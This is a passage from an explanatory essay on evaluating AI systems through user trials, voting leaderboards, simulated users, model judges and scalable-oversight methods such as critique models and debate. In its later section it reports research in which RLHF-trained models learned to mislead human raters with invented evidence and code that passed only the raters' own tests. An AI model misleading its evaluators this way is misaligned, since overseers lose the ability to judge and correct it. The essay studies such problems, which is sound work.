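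In the crossword task, people rated TextDavinci as much more helpful than the other models, but its help significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles. On another, they did worse with it. Lee and colleagues suggest that people mistook its fluent, confident wrong answers for help.

Two reasonable measures of effort can rank models differently. When people wrote metaphors, they made the fewest changes to TextDavinci's sentences but finished soonest with another model, Davinci. If the bank's analysts edited the model's draft reports, the bank would have to decide in advance whether to count edits or minutes, and minutes are closer to what it pays for.

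Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, built a similar platform called CheckMate. People ranging from undergraduates to professors used three language models to help them prove theorems, without knowing which model they were using. They rated every response from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness, and the researchers published 261 of these interactions.

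The two ratings usually rose together, but not always. One response contained several critical errors, yet the participant found it somewhat useful because it outlined a correct proof and named the right theorem. Other responses were correct but too long to be much help. The records also show that some people pasted in the whole problem, while others asked only for a definition or a single step. When a model made a mistake, some people corrected it repeatedly without success. A test that gives each model the full problem once would miss most of this.

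Current models are far better at mathematics than the ones in these two studies, so the rankings are only of historical interest. High test scores still don't guarantee satisfactory work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities. Such a model might still help an employee finish sooner, but only a trial with employees would show whether it does.

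### Voting sites

Interactive studies are usually small, but a public website can collect millions of judgements. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, visitors type any request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which also underlies reward models. If one model leads another by 100 points, voters are expected to prefer it about 64% of the time.

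The site's strengths are that people bring their own requests and don't know which company made which answer. But visitors are self-selected, so they may not resemble the users a developer has in mind. They also vote straight after reading, before they have tried the code or followed the advice. Their votes measure immediate approval, which can be misleading, as the GPT-4o update showed.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the rules also favoured large companies. Some had tested many unreleased versions of a model in private and published only the best result. The paper counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. Large companies also received more of the voting data, which they could use to train models to win votes.

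Choosing the best of several results exaggerates a model's quality even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each rating has a random error of about 10 points. The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. This corresponds to winning only 52% of votes instead of 50%, but it can change the ranking when the leading models are close.

The operators replied that they invited every developer to submit more models, so it was not unfair for one company to test more often than another. They also objected that the critics' simulation treated the versions as equally good, whereas in practice a company may be picking one that really is better. The objection is fair, but picking the highest-rated of several unequal versions still tends to overstate its rating. The operators can remove this error by rating the chosen version only on votes cast after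 the choice. Companies that tested more would still have had more chances to learn what voters like, and the open invitation most helps those that can afford to build 27 versions.

### Novelty and changing models

A vote or a short trial also captures people's first reactions, which may not last. In the HALIE study, people were as willing to go on talking to Davinci as to TextDavinci, although they rated Davinci lower on most other qualities. The researchers wanted to know whether this would persist once the novelty had worn off. Between weeks 2 and 8 of the laboratory trial, people with language models came to think the models less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

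People may also become better at using a system with practice. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with the main AI tool, but that doesn't rule out improvement over months. If the bank ran its trial for several weeks, it could compare the first week with the last to see whether the benefit was growing or shrinking.

The longer a trial lasts, the more likely a newer model will appear before it ends. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as companies released them, including one that arrived four days before the trial finished. This was realistic, since people outside the laboratory could also have switched, but the result applies to a changing mixture of models. Keeping one version throughout would have made the result clearer, but that model would already have been out of date.

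The bank controls the fraud model, so it can keep the version fixed during a trial. When a new version arrives, the bank can easily run it on the same payments without the analysts. If the new version makes the same kinds of mistakes less often, the bank can estimate how the analysts would do with it from records of how they relied on the old one. If it makes new kinds of mistakes or presents its advice differently, that estimate is unreliable and the bank needs at least a small new trial. Using simulated participants would be quicker, but the bank would first have to check that they behave like its analysts.

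## Using simulated users and model judges in place of people

Developers often need more human reactions than people can supply. If a chatbot learns from 10,000 practice conversations and developers try three five-minute continuations of each, people would have to talk to it for 2,500 hours. Early versions may also be too unreliable for customers to use. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, add that researchers can control and repeat a simulation.

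Substitutes for people differ in what they replace:

| Substitute | What it does | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | Learns to do the user's task from the information the user would see | A program looks for fraud using the payment, the score and an explanation |
| *Simulated user* | Plays the person during training or testing, usually with a language model | A language model plays a customer whose card the bank has declined |
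| *Model judge* | Grades outputs in place of a human rater | A language model picks the more useful of two alerts |

### Checking whether information could help

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) developed trained predictors for this purpose, called SimEvals, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They give a program the same information that participants in a user study would see, train it to answer the study's question, and measure its accuracy on new cases. The bank might find that a predictor is 80% accurate with the payment and score, still 80% when a SHAP explanation is added, and 88% when the customer's recent purchases are added instead. It could then save its analysts' time by testing only the list of purchases with them.

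The researchers tried this on three tasks: predicting a model's output, predicting how the output would change if the input changed, and finding faults in a model. Explanations that gave the predictors a large advantage also tended to help people.

A predictor trains on many examples and reads every line, so its success shows that an explanation contains useful information, but not that a busy analyst would use it. Its failure is a better reason to drop an explanation than its success is to keep one, though an analyst might know something that makes the explanation useful, such as that a shop closed last year. These predictors learn the right answers, whereas the stand-ins that Hilgard and Shu used learned people's actual decisions, including their mistakes, which requires collecting data from people first.

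### Rewarding a reply by how the conversation turns out

Reward models usually score one reply at a time, which favours a full answer now over a question that would lead to a better answer later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used simulated users to reward the later result:

1. A language model receives a goal, such as producing a particular article, and plays a user who wants to achieve it. The assistant can't see the goal.
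2. The assistant writes several possible replies to the user's latest message.
3. The simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation from each reply for a few turns.
4. A program scores the continuations and averages the scores for each reply.
5. Training makes the replies with higher averages more probable.

The score for a conversation is

success − min(*λ* × length, 1) + judge's score,

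where success measures how well the result meets the goal, length counts the words and word fragments in the conversation, and a model judge gives 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement. Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot for help with disputing a payment, and *λ* is 0.0005. If the chatbot immediately drafts the wrong kind of letter, the conversation might reach a success of 0.6 after 1,600 fragments, with 0.5 from the judge, for a total of 0.3. If it first asks whether the customer recognises the shop, it might reach 0.9 after 800 fragments, with 0.8 from the judge, for a total of 1.3. The question earns the higher reward although it contains no help by itself.

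In simulated tests of document editing, coding and mathematics, the trained models improved task results by 18.5% on average over the best comparison model. The absolute gains were often modest. In mathematics, for example, the best trained version reached 16.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for a model instructed to ask questions.

The researchers then had 201 online workers write documents with an assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time. This is good evidence that training a model with simulated users can help real people write, but it doesn't cover coding and mathematics, where GPT-4o mini simulated every user.

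The company humans& took a similar approach in October 2026, training its collaboration model Ampersand v0.1 against a user simulator called Persimmon. A high score with the simulator used in training is weak evidence that a model will suit people, because training directly rewarded that score. How well the model suits people depends largely on how closely the simulator resembles them.

### Building and checking a simulated user

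The easiest way to simulate a user is to tell a language model to act as one. But such models have learned to be helpful assistants and tend to write clear, cooperative messages, while real people often reveal what they want bit by bit. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) therefore trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the users' side of real chatbot conversations. According to Microsoft's description, a developer gives the model a goal, and it writes the opening message and follow-ups and determines when the conversation ends.

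A model that learns to copy people's words may pick up their style and miss their opinions. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, give the example of a news reader who often uses emojis. A simulator can reproduce the emojis while taking the opposite side of the argument. HumanLM tries to learn the reasons behind a response as well as the response itself:

1. The researchers collected 216,000 public responses from 26,000 people, including book reviews, political comments and conversations with chatbots. For most of these sources, a language model summarised each person's earlier responses in a profile.
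2. Given a profile and something new to respond to, the simulator describes one aspect of the person's state of mind, such as a belief, an emotion or a stance.
3. A model judge compares several such descriptions with what the person really wrote, and scores them from 0 to 1. It scores them together because, one at a time, it might give full marks to both "direct, without explanation" and a more accurate description that mentions sarcasm.
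4. The simulator also writes whole responses, which the judge scores in the same way. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring descriptions and responses more probable.

The researchers tested the simulator on each source's latest material, which they had held back from training. They also used a different judge from the one in training, so that the simulator couldn't score well merely by fitting the training judge. HumanLM's responses scored an average of 13.2% for how well they matched the real ones, compared with 9.5% for the same model before training. The improvement is clear, but the score is still low for a program meant to predict what particular people will say.

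111 online workers each wrote a response to a post about a personal dilemma, then compared it with responses from three simulators. Of these workers, 41.4% judged HumanLM's response the most similar to their own, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two simulators. Chance alone would give each simulator about 33%.

Simulators also have to work with incomplete profiles, since a bank may know a customer's age and little else. In *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators*, Choi addresses this by hiding each of the five parts of a profile 60% of the time during training. A version of HumanLM trained this way kept 86–90% of its full score when given only one part.

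People don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice, which limits how accurately any simulator can predict their answers. In an interview with the podcast Latent Space, Joon Park, who founded the simulation company Simile, describes simulations of individuals that reproduced their answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a simulator at that level would match 68% of their original answers. A developer who reports only the ratio leaves out how consistent the people were.

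Some checks on simulated users provide less evidence of realism than they seem to. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes a collection of about 8.3 billion simulated people, roughly one for everyone alive, with profiles drawn from 1,290 possible attributes. They can answer surveys, talk to chatbots and try out websites and apps. In 400 controlled trials, the simulated people showed or withheld a behaviour as instructed 366 times (91.5%). Six human raters rated the quality of a set of profiles based on real sources at an average of 4.1 out of 5.

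These results show that the simulated people follow instructions and that the profiles are well made, but not that an impatient customer played by a language model gives up at the same point as a real one. To test this, researchers have to compare the simulated behaviour with people's behaviour in the same task. *MatrAIx* recommends the system for screening products before release and says that consequential decisions still require human studies.

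### What happens when real people take over

The most useful comparison so far judged user simulators by the assistants trained with them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to act as a user. Another was the same model after training on messages that real users had sent to chatbots.

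The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better one, for at least five turns. The table also shows the assistants' scores out of 100 from model judges in simulated conversations:

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real messages | Preferred by real people to the original |
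|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

With the role-playing user, each method raised scores by 20 points, so a developer who tested only that way would have had no reason to choose between them. Real people could hardly tell the first trained assistant from the original, but they clearly preferred the second. The second assistant's scores also fell less when the simulated user changed, so developers can detect the problem before recruiting anyone by testing an assistant on a simulator it didn't train with.

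More elaborate role-playing helped somewhat. In an automated test on 1,024 real requests, an assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the original 55.4% of the time. Starting each practice conversation with a real person's message raised this to 59.9%, and adding personalities such as "impatient" raised it to 61.3%. The simulator trained on real messages reached 68.4%. Using a larger language model made this simulator significantly more useful but did little for the role-playing one, perhaps because a more capable model writes more fluently but no more like a typical user. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) also try to generate less accommodating users for testing.

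The automated test used conversations from the same collection as the simulator's training data, which probably favoured the simulator. The study with people did not have this problem, but it covered only writing, and the assistant had just 3 billion parameters.

CollabLLM was also trained with a role-playing user, yet real people were more satisfied with it. The two experiments differed in their assistants, their rewards and their questions to participants, so we can't tell which difference mattered. CollabLLM may have done better because its reward included how closely the finished document matched a real article, which a simulated user's politeness can't inflate. Training with a role-playing user can therefore produce a better assistant, but developers can't assume that it has.

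Training on real messages worked best for Suh and colleagues, whereas imitating people's text was the worst of the methods tried for HumanLM. Both results can hold because the HumanLM test measures whether a simulator makes the same points as one particular person, while an assistant in training needs to meet the vague requests, changes of mind and half-finished sentences that people in general produce. A simulator could be poor at predicting any individual and still provide useful practice.

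### Missing answers and distorted groups

Simulated people often get the average roughly right but miss much of the variety. Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* (2026) took a question from an earlier survey and asked 120 simulated professionals what field the work of studying people's needs and recommending product improvements belonged to. About 70% of the 604 human respondents used a term related to "UX" (user experience), compared with 84% of the simulated ones.

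Both surveys supported the conclusion that no other name had replaced UX. The simulated answers contained far fewer distinct terms, although the human sample was five times as large and would have produced more of them anyway. The simulation platform also sometimes reworded the question, which may have affected the result. For the bank, the danger is that simulated customers would all mention the obvious complaint about declined cards. If 3% of real customers have a problem that the simulator never produces, creating another thousand simulated customers won't reveal it.

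Language models reproduce average survey answers more easily than differences between groups. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT answer as respondents to a US election survey. Its average ratings of political and social groups were close to the real ones, but its answers varied less, and estimates based on them of how attitudes depend on people's characteristics often differed significantly from the survey's. Small changes in the prompt's wording also altered the results, and the same prompt gave different results three months later.

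In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) told language models to answer as members of a group. The answers could resemble what outsiders think about that group more than what its members say. The models also made members of a group too similar to each other. A bank that asked simulated blind customers about its app might learn what difficulties sighted people imagine they have.

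Both studies used older models, and newer ones may do better. But researchers often don't provide the information a reader would need to check whether they do. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 studies that used simulated people and found that many didn't clearly specify which population they meant to represent. Most described people by only a few social and demographic characteristics.

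### How well model judges agree with raters

A model judge has an easier task than a simulated user because it responds to finished text and doesn't have to invent what a person would do next. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the experts themselves.

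The same paper documented several biases, each with a practical check:

| Bias | What the researchers found | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Position | When two similar answers swapped places, GPT-4 kept the same verdict only 65% of the time | Ask twice with the order reversed, and count a changed verdict as a tie |
| Length | Padding an answer with repetition fooled GPT-3.5 91% of the time and GPT-4 9% of the time | Add padded copies of some answers and see whether their grades rise |
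| Self-preference | Some judges seemed to favour their own answers, though the data were too limited to be sure | Use a judge from a different family of models |

These rates describe models from 2023, and current judges should do much better. A developer still has to run the checks, because a new judge may have different biases. A high agreement rate can also hide a consistent bias. If a judge agrees with analysts on 85% of pairs of alerts but chooses the longer alert whenever they disagree, a developer who trains a model on its choices will get longer alerts.

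Developers also train models on the verdicts of model judges, which costs much less than paying raters. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one model to summarise texts using a language model's preferences and another using people's. Human raters preferred the first model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time and the second's 73% of the time, a negligible difference. AI feedback is a reasonable substitute for human feedback where the judge already predicts people's preferences well, as it probably does for short summaries. Developers can't use it to discover preferences that the judge has never learned, such as how one bank's analysts like their alerts.

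Like HumanLM's developers, Suh and colleagues used different judges for training and testing. The three judges in the test on 1,024 requests ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, but the best assistant won 68.4% of comparisons with the original when they judged and 58.1% when people did. Part of this gap may come from the different tasks. A developer could have relied on the judges to rank the assistants, but not to decide whether the improvement justified its cost.

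### A test for replacing raters

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical test for this decision in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It asks whether the judge agrees with a group of raters about as well as one of their own members does:

1. At least three people label the same sample of items. Between 50 and 100 items are often enough.
2. The developer sets one person aside, and checks for each item whether the judge or that person agrees better with the rest of the group. If they do equally well, both get credit.
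3. Let *J* be the share of items on which the judge gets credit, and *P* the person's share. The developer tests whether *J* is greater than *P* − *ε*, where *ε* is an allowance for the fact that the judge is cheaper.
4. The developer repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose three analysts and a judge label 100 alerts as useful or not. The judge agrees with the second and third analysts better than the first analyst does on 12 alerts, worse on 14, and equally well on 74. *J* is then 0.86 and *P* is 0.88. With *ε* at 0.15, the judge succeeds against the first analyst, since a true gap as large as 0.15 would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. With *ε* at 0.05, the same data would not be enough for the judge to succeed.

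The choice of *ε* therefore matters a great deal. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers and 0.2 when they are experts, whose time costs more. The higher value makes economic sense, but it means that a judge can replace experts even if it is measurably worse. A judge will also pass more easily if the raters are careless, because they set a low standard. The bank should first make sure that its analysts are reliable enough to be worth matching, and repeat the test whenever it changes the judge, the instructions or the kind of alert.

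### How many real judgements to keep

Passing the test doesn't make the judge's figures correct. To correct them, the bank can have people check a random sample of the same cases. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives the general method, which for an average comes down to

corrected estimate = *J*_all + (*H* − *J*_checked),

where *J*_all is the judge's average over all the cases, and *H* and *J*_checked are the people's and the judge's averages over the checked ones.

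Say the judge calls 82% of 10,000 alerts useful. Analysts check 400 of them, chosen at random:

| | Judge: useful | Judge: not useful |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts: useful | 264 | 16 |
| Analysts: not useful | 60 | 60 |

The analysts consider 280 of the 400 alerts useful (70%), and the judge considers 324 useful (81%). The corrected estimate is 82 + (70 − 81), or 71%, with a margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points. The uncorrected 82% has a margin of less than one point because the judge graded so many alerts, but it is about 11 points too high. Having the judge grade another 10,000 alerts would narrow that margin without correcting the overestimate.

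The analysts' 400 answers alone would have given 70% with a margin of 4.5 points, so the judge has added very little. Its verdicts differ from theirs on 19% of the alerts, which is too often for its thousands of other verdicts to help much. Reducing the weight of the judge's figures to 0.6 gives an estimate of 70 + 0.6 × (82 − 81), or 70.6%, and lowers the margin slightly, to about 3.9 points.

This suggests a way to decide how many real judgements to collect. If people and the judge disagree on a share *d* of yes-or-no cases, and the bank wants a margin of *m*, it needs at most about

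*n* = 4*d*/*m*²

checked cases, as long as the judge has graded many more. For a margin of five points, a judge that disagrees with people 19% of the time needs about 300 checks, and one that disagrees 5% of the time needs 80. With no judge at all, the bank would need about 340. A pilot of 100 cases is usually enough to estimate *d* and see whether the judge is worth using.

These numbers apply to each group the bank cares about, not just to the total. If the judge overrates alerts about older customers by 20 points and underrates those about younger ones by 20, the errors would cancel out in an even mix of the two groups. To detect them with the weaker judge, the bank would need to check 300 alerts for each group.

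The same correction works for simulated users if each real person has a simulated counterpart with the same profile and task. The bank averages the differences between each person's result and their counterpart's, then uses that average to correct the result of the larger simulation. *n* counts people rather than messages, because one person's messages resemble each other. For outcomes such as minutes or money, the bank uses the measured variance of the differences in place of *d*.

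Simulation is most useful early on, when the bank has 20 versions of a chatbot and wants to discard the worst 15. The bank should include a second simulator that wasn't used in training, and have real people try a few of the rejected versions in case customers would like them. For the remaining versions, it needs as many human judgements as given above.

The bank also has to collect a fresh sample after each round of training to catch over-optimisation. If the gap between the judge and the analysts grows from 11 points to 20, the bank should stop training on that judge's verdicts until it has fixed the cause.

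## When people cannot judge the work reliably

Checking a model judge against a sample of analysts' verdicts works only if the analysts are usually right. Every method that uses people to train or test a system depends on the same assumption, but models now produce work that few people can check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts. Eigner, Süli and Hollós point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) that this is more than human referees could read in any reasonable time.

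Raters can misjudge work for different reasons. Suppose a language model writes the bank a 40-page report concluding that a chain of companies is laundering money. An analyst who knows little about company law can't tell whether the ownership structure is unusual. An analyst who knows the law may have only ten minutes for a check that takes two days. Even with enough knowledge and time, an analyst may find the report so persuasive that she accepts a conclusion she would have rejected after reading the bank records alone. To find out which problem it has, the bank could give some analysts more time, ask a specialist to check the same report, and show other analysts the records without the report. Persuasion is the hardest of these problems for training, because a model rewarded for approval can learn to be persuasive.

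### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on people's ratings of similar arguments and one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. Raters in a pilot had mostly used a few simple tests to check programs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

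People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval of all outputs (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
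|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were correct barely more often than before. The raters and time limits stayed the same, so the outputs must have become harder to judge. The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58% of the full set. Models rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

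Today's models are far more capable than these, so the percentages are of historical interest. Wen and colleagues also gave every group a time limit, and raters with more time might have been misled less often.

The more recent *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people still accept persuasive wrong answers, though its user study compared ways of presenting answers rather than a model before and after training. People accepted more answers when they saw a model's reasoning or an explanation, and many of the extra answers were wrong. *False trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was lowest when people saw arguments both for and against an answer.

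False trust can be low even when raters miss many errors. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and people accept all of those and half of the wrong ones. Then 5 of the 95 accepted answers are wrong, so false trust is about 5%. Training on these verdicts would still reward half of the model's errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people checking AI answers, also found that judges are hard to help when they can see the output of a system they know is usually right.

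### When the answer key is wrong

Hiring experts addresses the lack of knowledge, but experts make mistakes too. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The best AI agent, GPT-6 Astra with web access, got 49 right. Several more of its answers seemed wrong at first, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model was correct in every such case. Two other problems did not specify a convention, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

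Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions were wrong, but a few are enough to distort a score. Here is what could happen if a 50-question test had four wrong answers in its key:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 46 questions with a correct key | 45 right | 45 right |
| 4 questions with a wrong key | All right | Repeats the experts' four mistakes |
| True score | 49 (98%) | 45 (90%) |
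| Measured score | 45 (90%) | 49 (98%) |

The faulty key reverses the ranking. Model B is an extreme case, but a model trained on experts' writing may well share some of their mistakes. Using this key for training would reward those mistakes and penalise correct answers.

Rechecking every answer that differs from the key would correct model A's score, since four of its five apparent errors are errors in the key. With a better model, a larger share of these differences will be due to the experts' mistakes. But a developer who tested only model B would never find the four errors this way, because B's answers match the key on those questions. Experts should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers that match.

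### Breaking the work into parts

People may be able to check a piece of work in parts even if they can't judge the whole. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Human-AI Complementarity* with 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web and quoted evidence for or against each claim. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

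The researchers then used raters' majority votes for the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident and kept the AI's verdicts for the rest. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the raters could see the AI's search results and quotations. Also showing raters the AI's verdict and reasoning helped them when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. The quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

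Practice may explain part of the gain from the quotations. In a later round, raters with more practice brought the combined accuracy to 90.3% without any help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. The AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made the raters less accurate. The answers treated as correct also came from human raters, though better ones, so they may contain errors.

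Sentences are unusually easy to split. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists as an open question which tasks people can usefully break up. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that some of the parts will still need difficult judgements, and that somebody has to combine the results. For example, the bank might run five tests before letting a model approve payments unattended, and each test might have a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss the fault only 0.03% of the time. If there is a 10% chance that none of the tests looks for that kind of fault, all five will miss it at least 10% of the time. Analysts who read every test correctly could still be far too confident if they assumed that the tests fail independently.

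For long tasks, the result also depends on how often people check and how many errors they catch. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, consider a task of 100 steps, each with at least a 95% chance of being correct if the earlier ones were. The chance that 13 steps in a row are all correct is then at least 0.95¹³, or 51%. If people check at least every 13 steps and correct 99% of the faulty stretches, the chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. If they corrected only 30%, the same formula would put the limit at 96%. Scientific reviewers may be closer to 30%. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little.

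### Critiques written by a model

Reviewers might find more errors if a model pointed them out. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained at OpenAI to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, recorded the changes, and ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers then trained the critic on these rankings with RLHF. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

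CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than the model's own but included fewer invented or trivial problems, so the contractors' main contribution was to remove these from the critiques.

The researchers also applied the critic to ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic found a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had found a problem. If it found problems in half of the "flawless" answers, it would have exposed serious ones in 12% of them all. McAleese and colleagues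 also didn't test whether training on the assisted ratings produced a better model.

Newer critics find many errors, but none finds them all. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions of information the papers should have contained. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence might also have scored well. Combining several critics finds more errors, but also gives people more false alarms to sort through.

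In mathematics, an AI checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes and outside experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, three AI reviews found nothing wrong with a repaired proof before OSVerify found an error that invalidated it. A review that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that the work is correct. A specific objection is more useful, because an expert can check it without reading the rest of the work.

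### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. The method relies on false claims being easier to expose than to defend. If one model says that two companies share an owner and the other denies it, the judge may need to check only the ownership record.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate. It did not improve among those who questioned a single adviser assigned to argue for either the true or the false answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining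 several judges' votes and giving more weight to confident ones worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

Debate helped these judges, but their verdicts were right only 57.6% of the time. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so these verdicts are a poor basis for training. The debate group had also started below the adviser group, which left it more room to improve. Judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the verdicts, so a developer who used only theirs would discard most of the data.

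*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser produced no overall gain. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, however, showing raters one argument for each verdict did not help. Carro and colleagues' survey of earlier work may explain why. It found that debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and helped less consistently otherwise. Results with weaker AI judges are also mixed, although *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues for using such judges to supply training rewards.

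### Formal checking

In mathematics and some programming, software can check an argument instead of a person. When the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement being proved follows from the axioms, however long or persuasive the argument is. People still need to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant.

Eigner and colleagues describe mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues found in Lean translations. One estimate used *m* + 5 derivatives where the original had *m* + 4. In another example, "odd" became "prime", and Lean still accepted the statement as well formed. The bank could have a similar problem with a proof that its software never approves a payment above £1,000. If the bank meant £1,000 a day, a thief could still make 20 payments of £900.

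Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a translation is faithful, but a person can still check a particular statement, which is usually much shorter than its proof. Eigner and colleagues recommend settling the claim before running any software, then translating the formal version back into ordinary language. They also change one assumption at a time. If the proof still passes without an assumption that should matter, the translation may be wrong. When a claim is ambiguous, they test both readings, and in their worked example one was true and the other false.

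Formal checking is the strongest of these remedies where people can use it, but much work has no formal version. Nobody has a formal definition of a useful fraud alert, for example, and even in OpenAI's mathematics release, only about 42% of the main results had a formal version.

### Whether people should judge only the goals

If machines become better than people at checking work, people could leave the checking to them and judge only goals and values. Li and colleagues defend a version of this division, in which people and institutions authorise and revise the goals while validated checks run automatically. For instance, a program can check whether a cited paper exists by searching for it. Jain and colleagues add that people are by definition the best authority on their own preferences, so they will still have something to contribute when AI is better at judging facts. The bank's directors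 would decide how many honest customers it may inconvenience to stop one fraud, and machines would check whether the model meets that standard.

The main objection is that people often need to understand the work to judge whether it has met the goal. Suppose a bank's directors ask for less harm to customers, and an AI system reports that complaints have fallen by 30%. Directors who looked only at the goal and the result would approve, but an analyst who knows the bank's website might notice that the latest update moved the complaints form to a page few customers find.

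Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about AI safety research. Researchers can't safely put a very capable system in a position to do serious harm just to see how it behaves, so they have to decide how much other tests reveal about it. This requires judging the work as well as the goal, and experts may get it wrong. If developers also train the system on reviewers' approval, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss, as Wen and colleagues found on a small scale.

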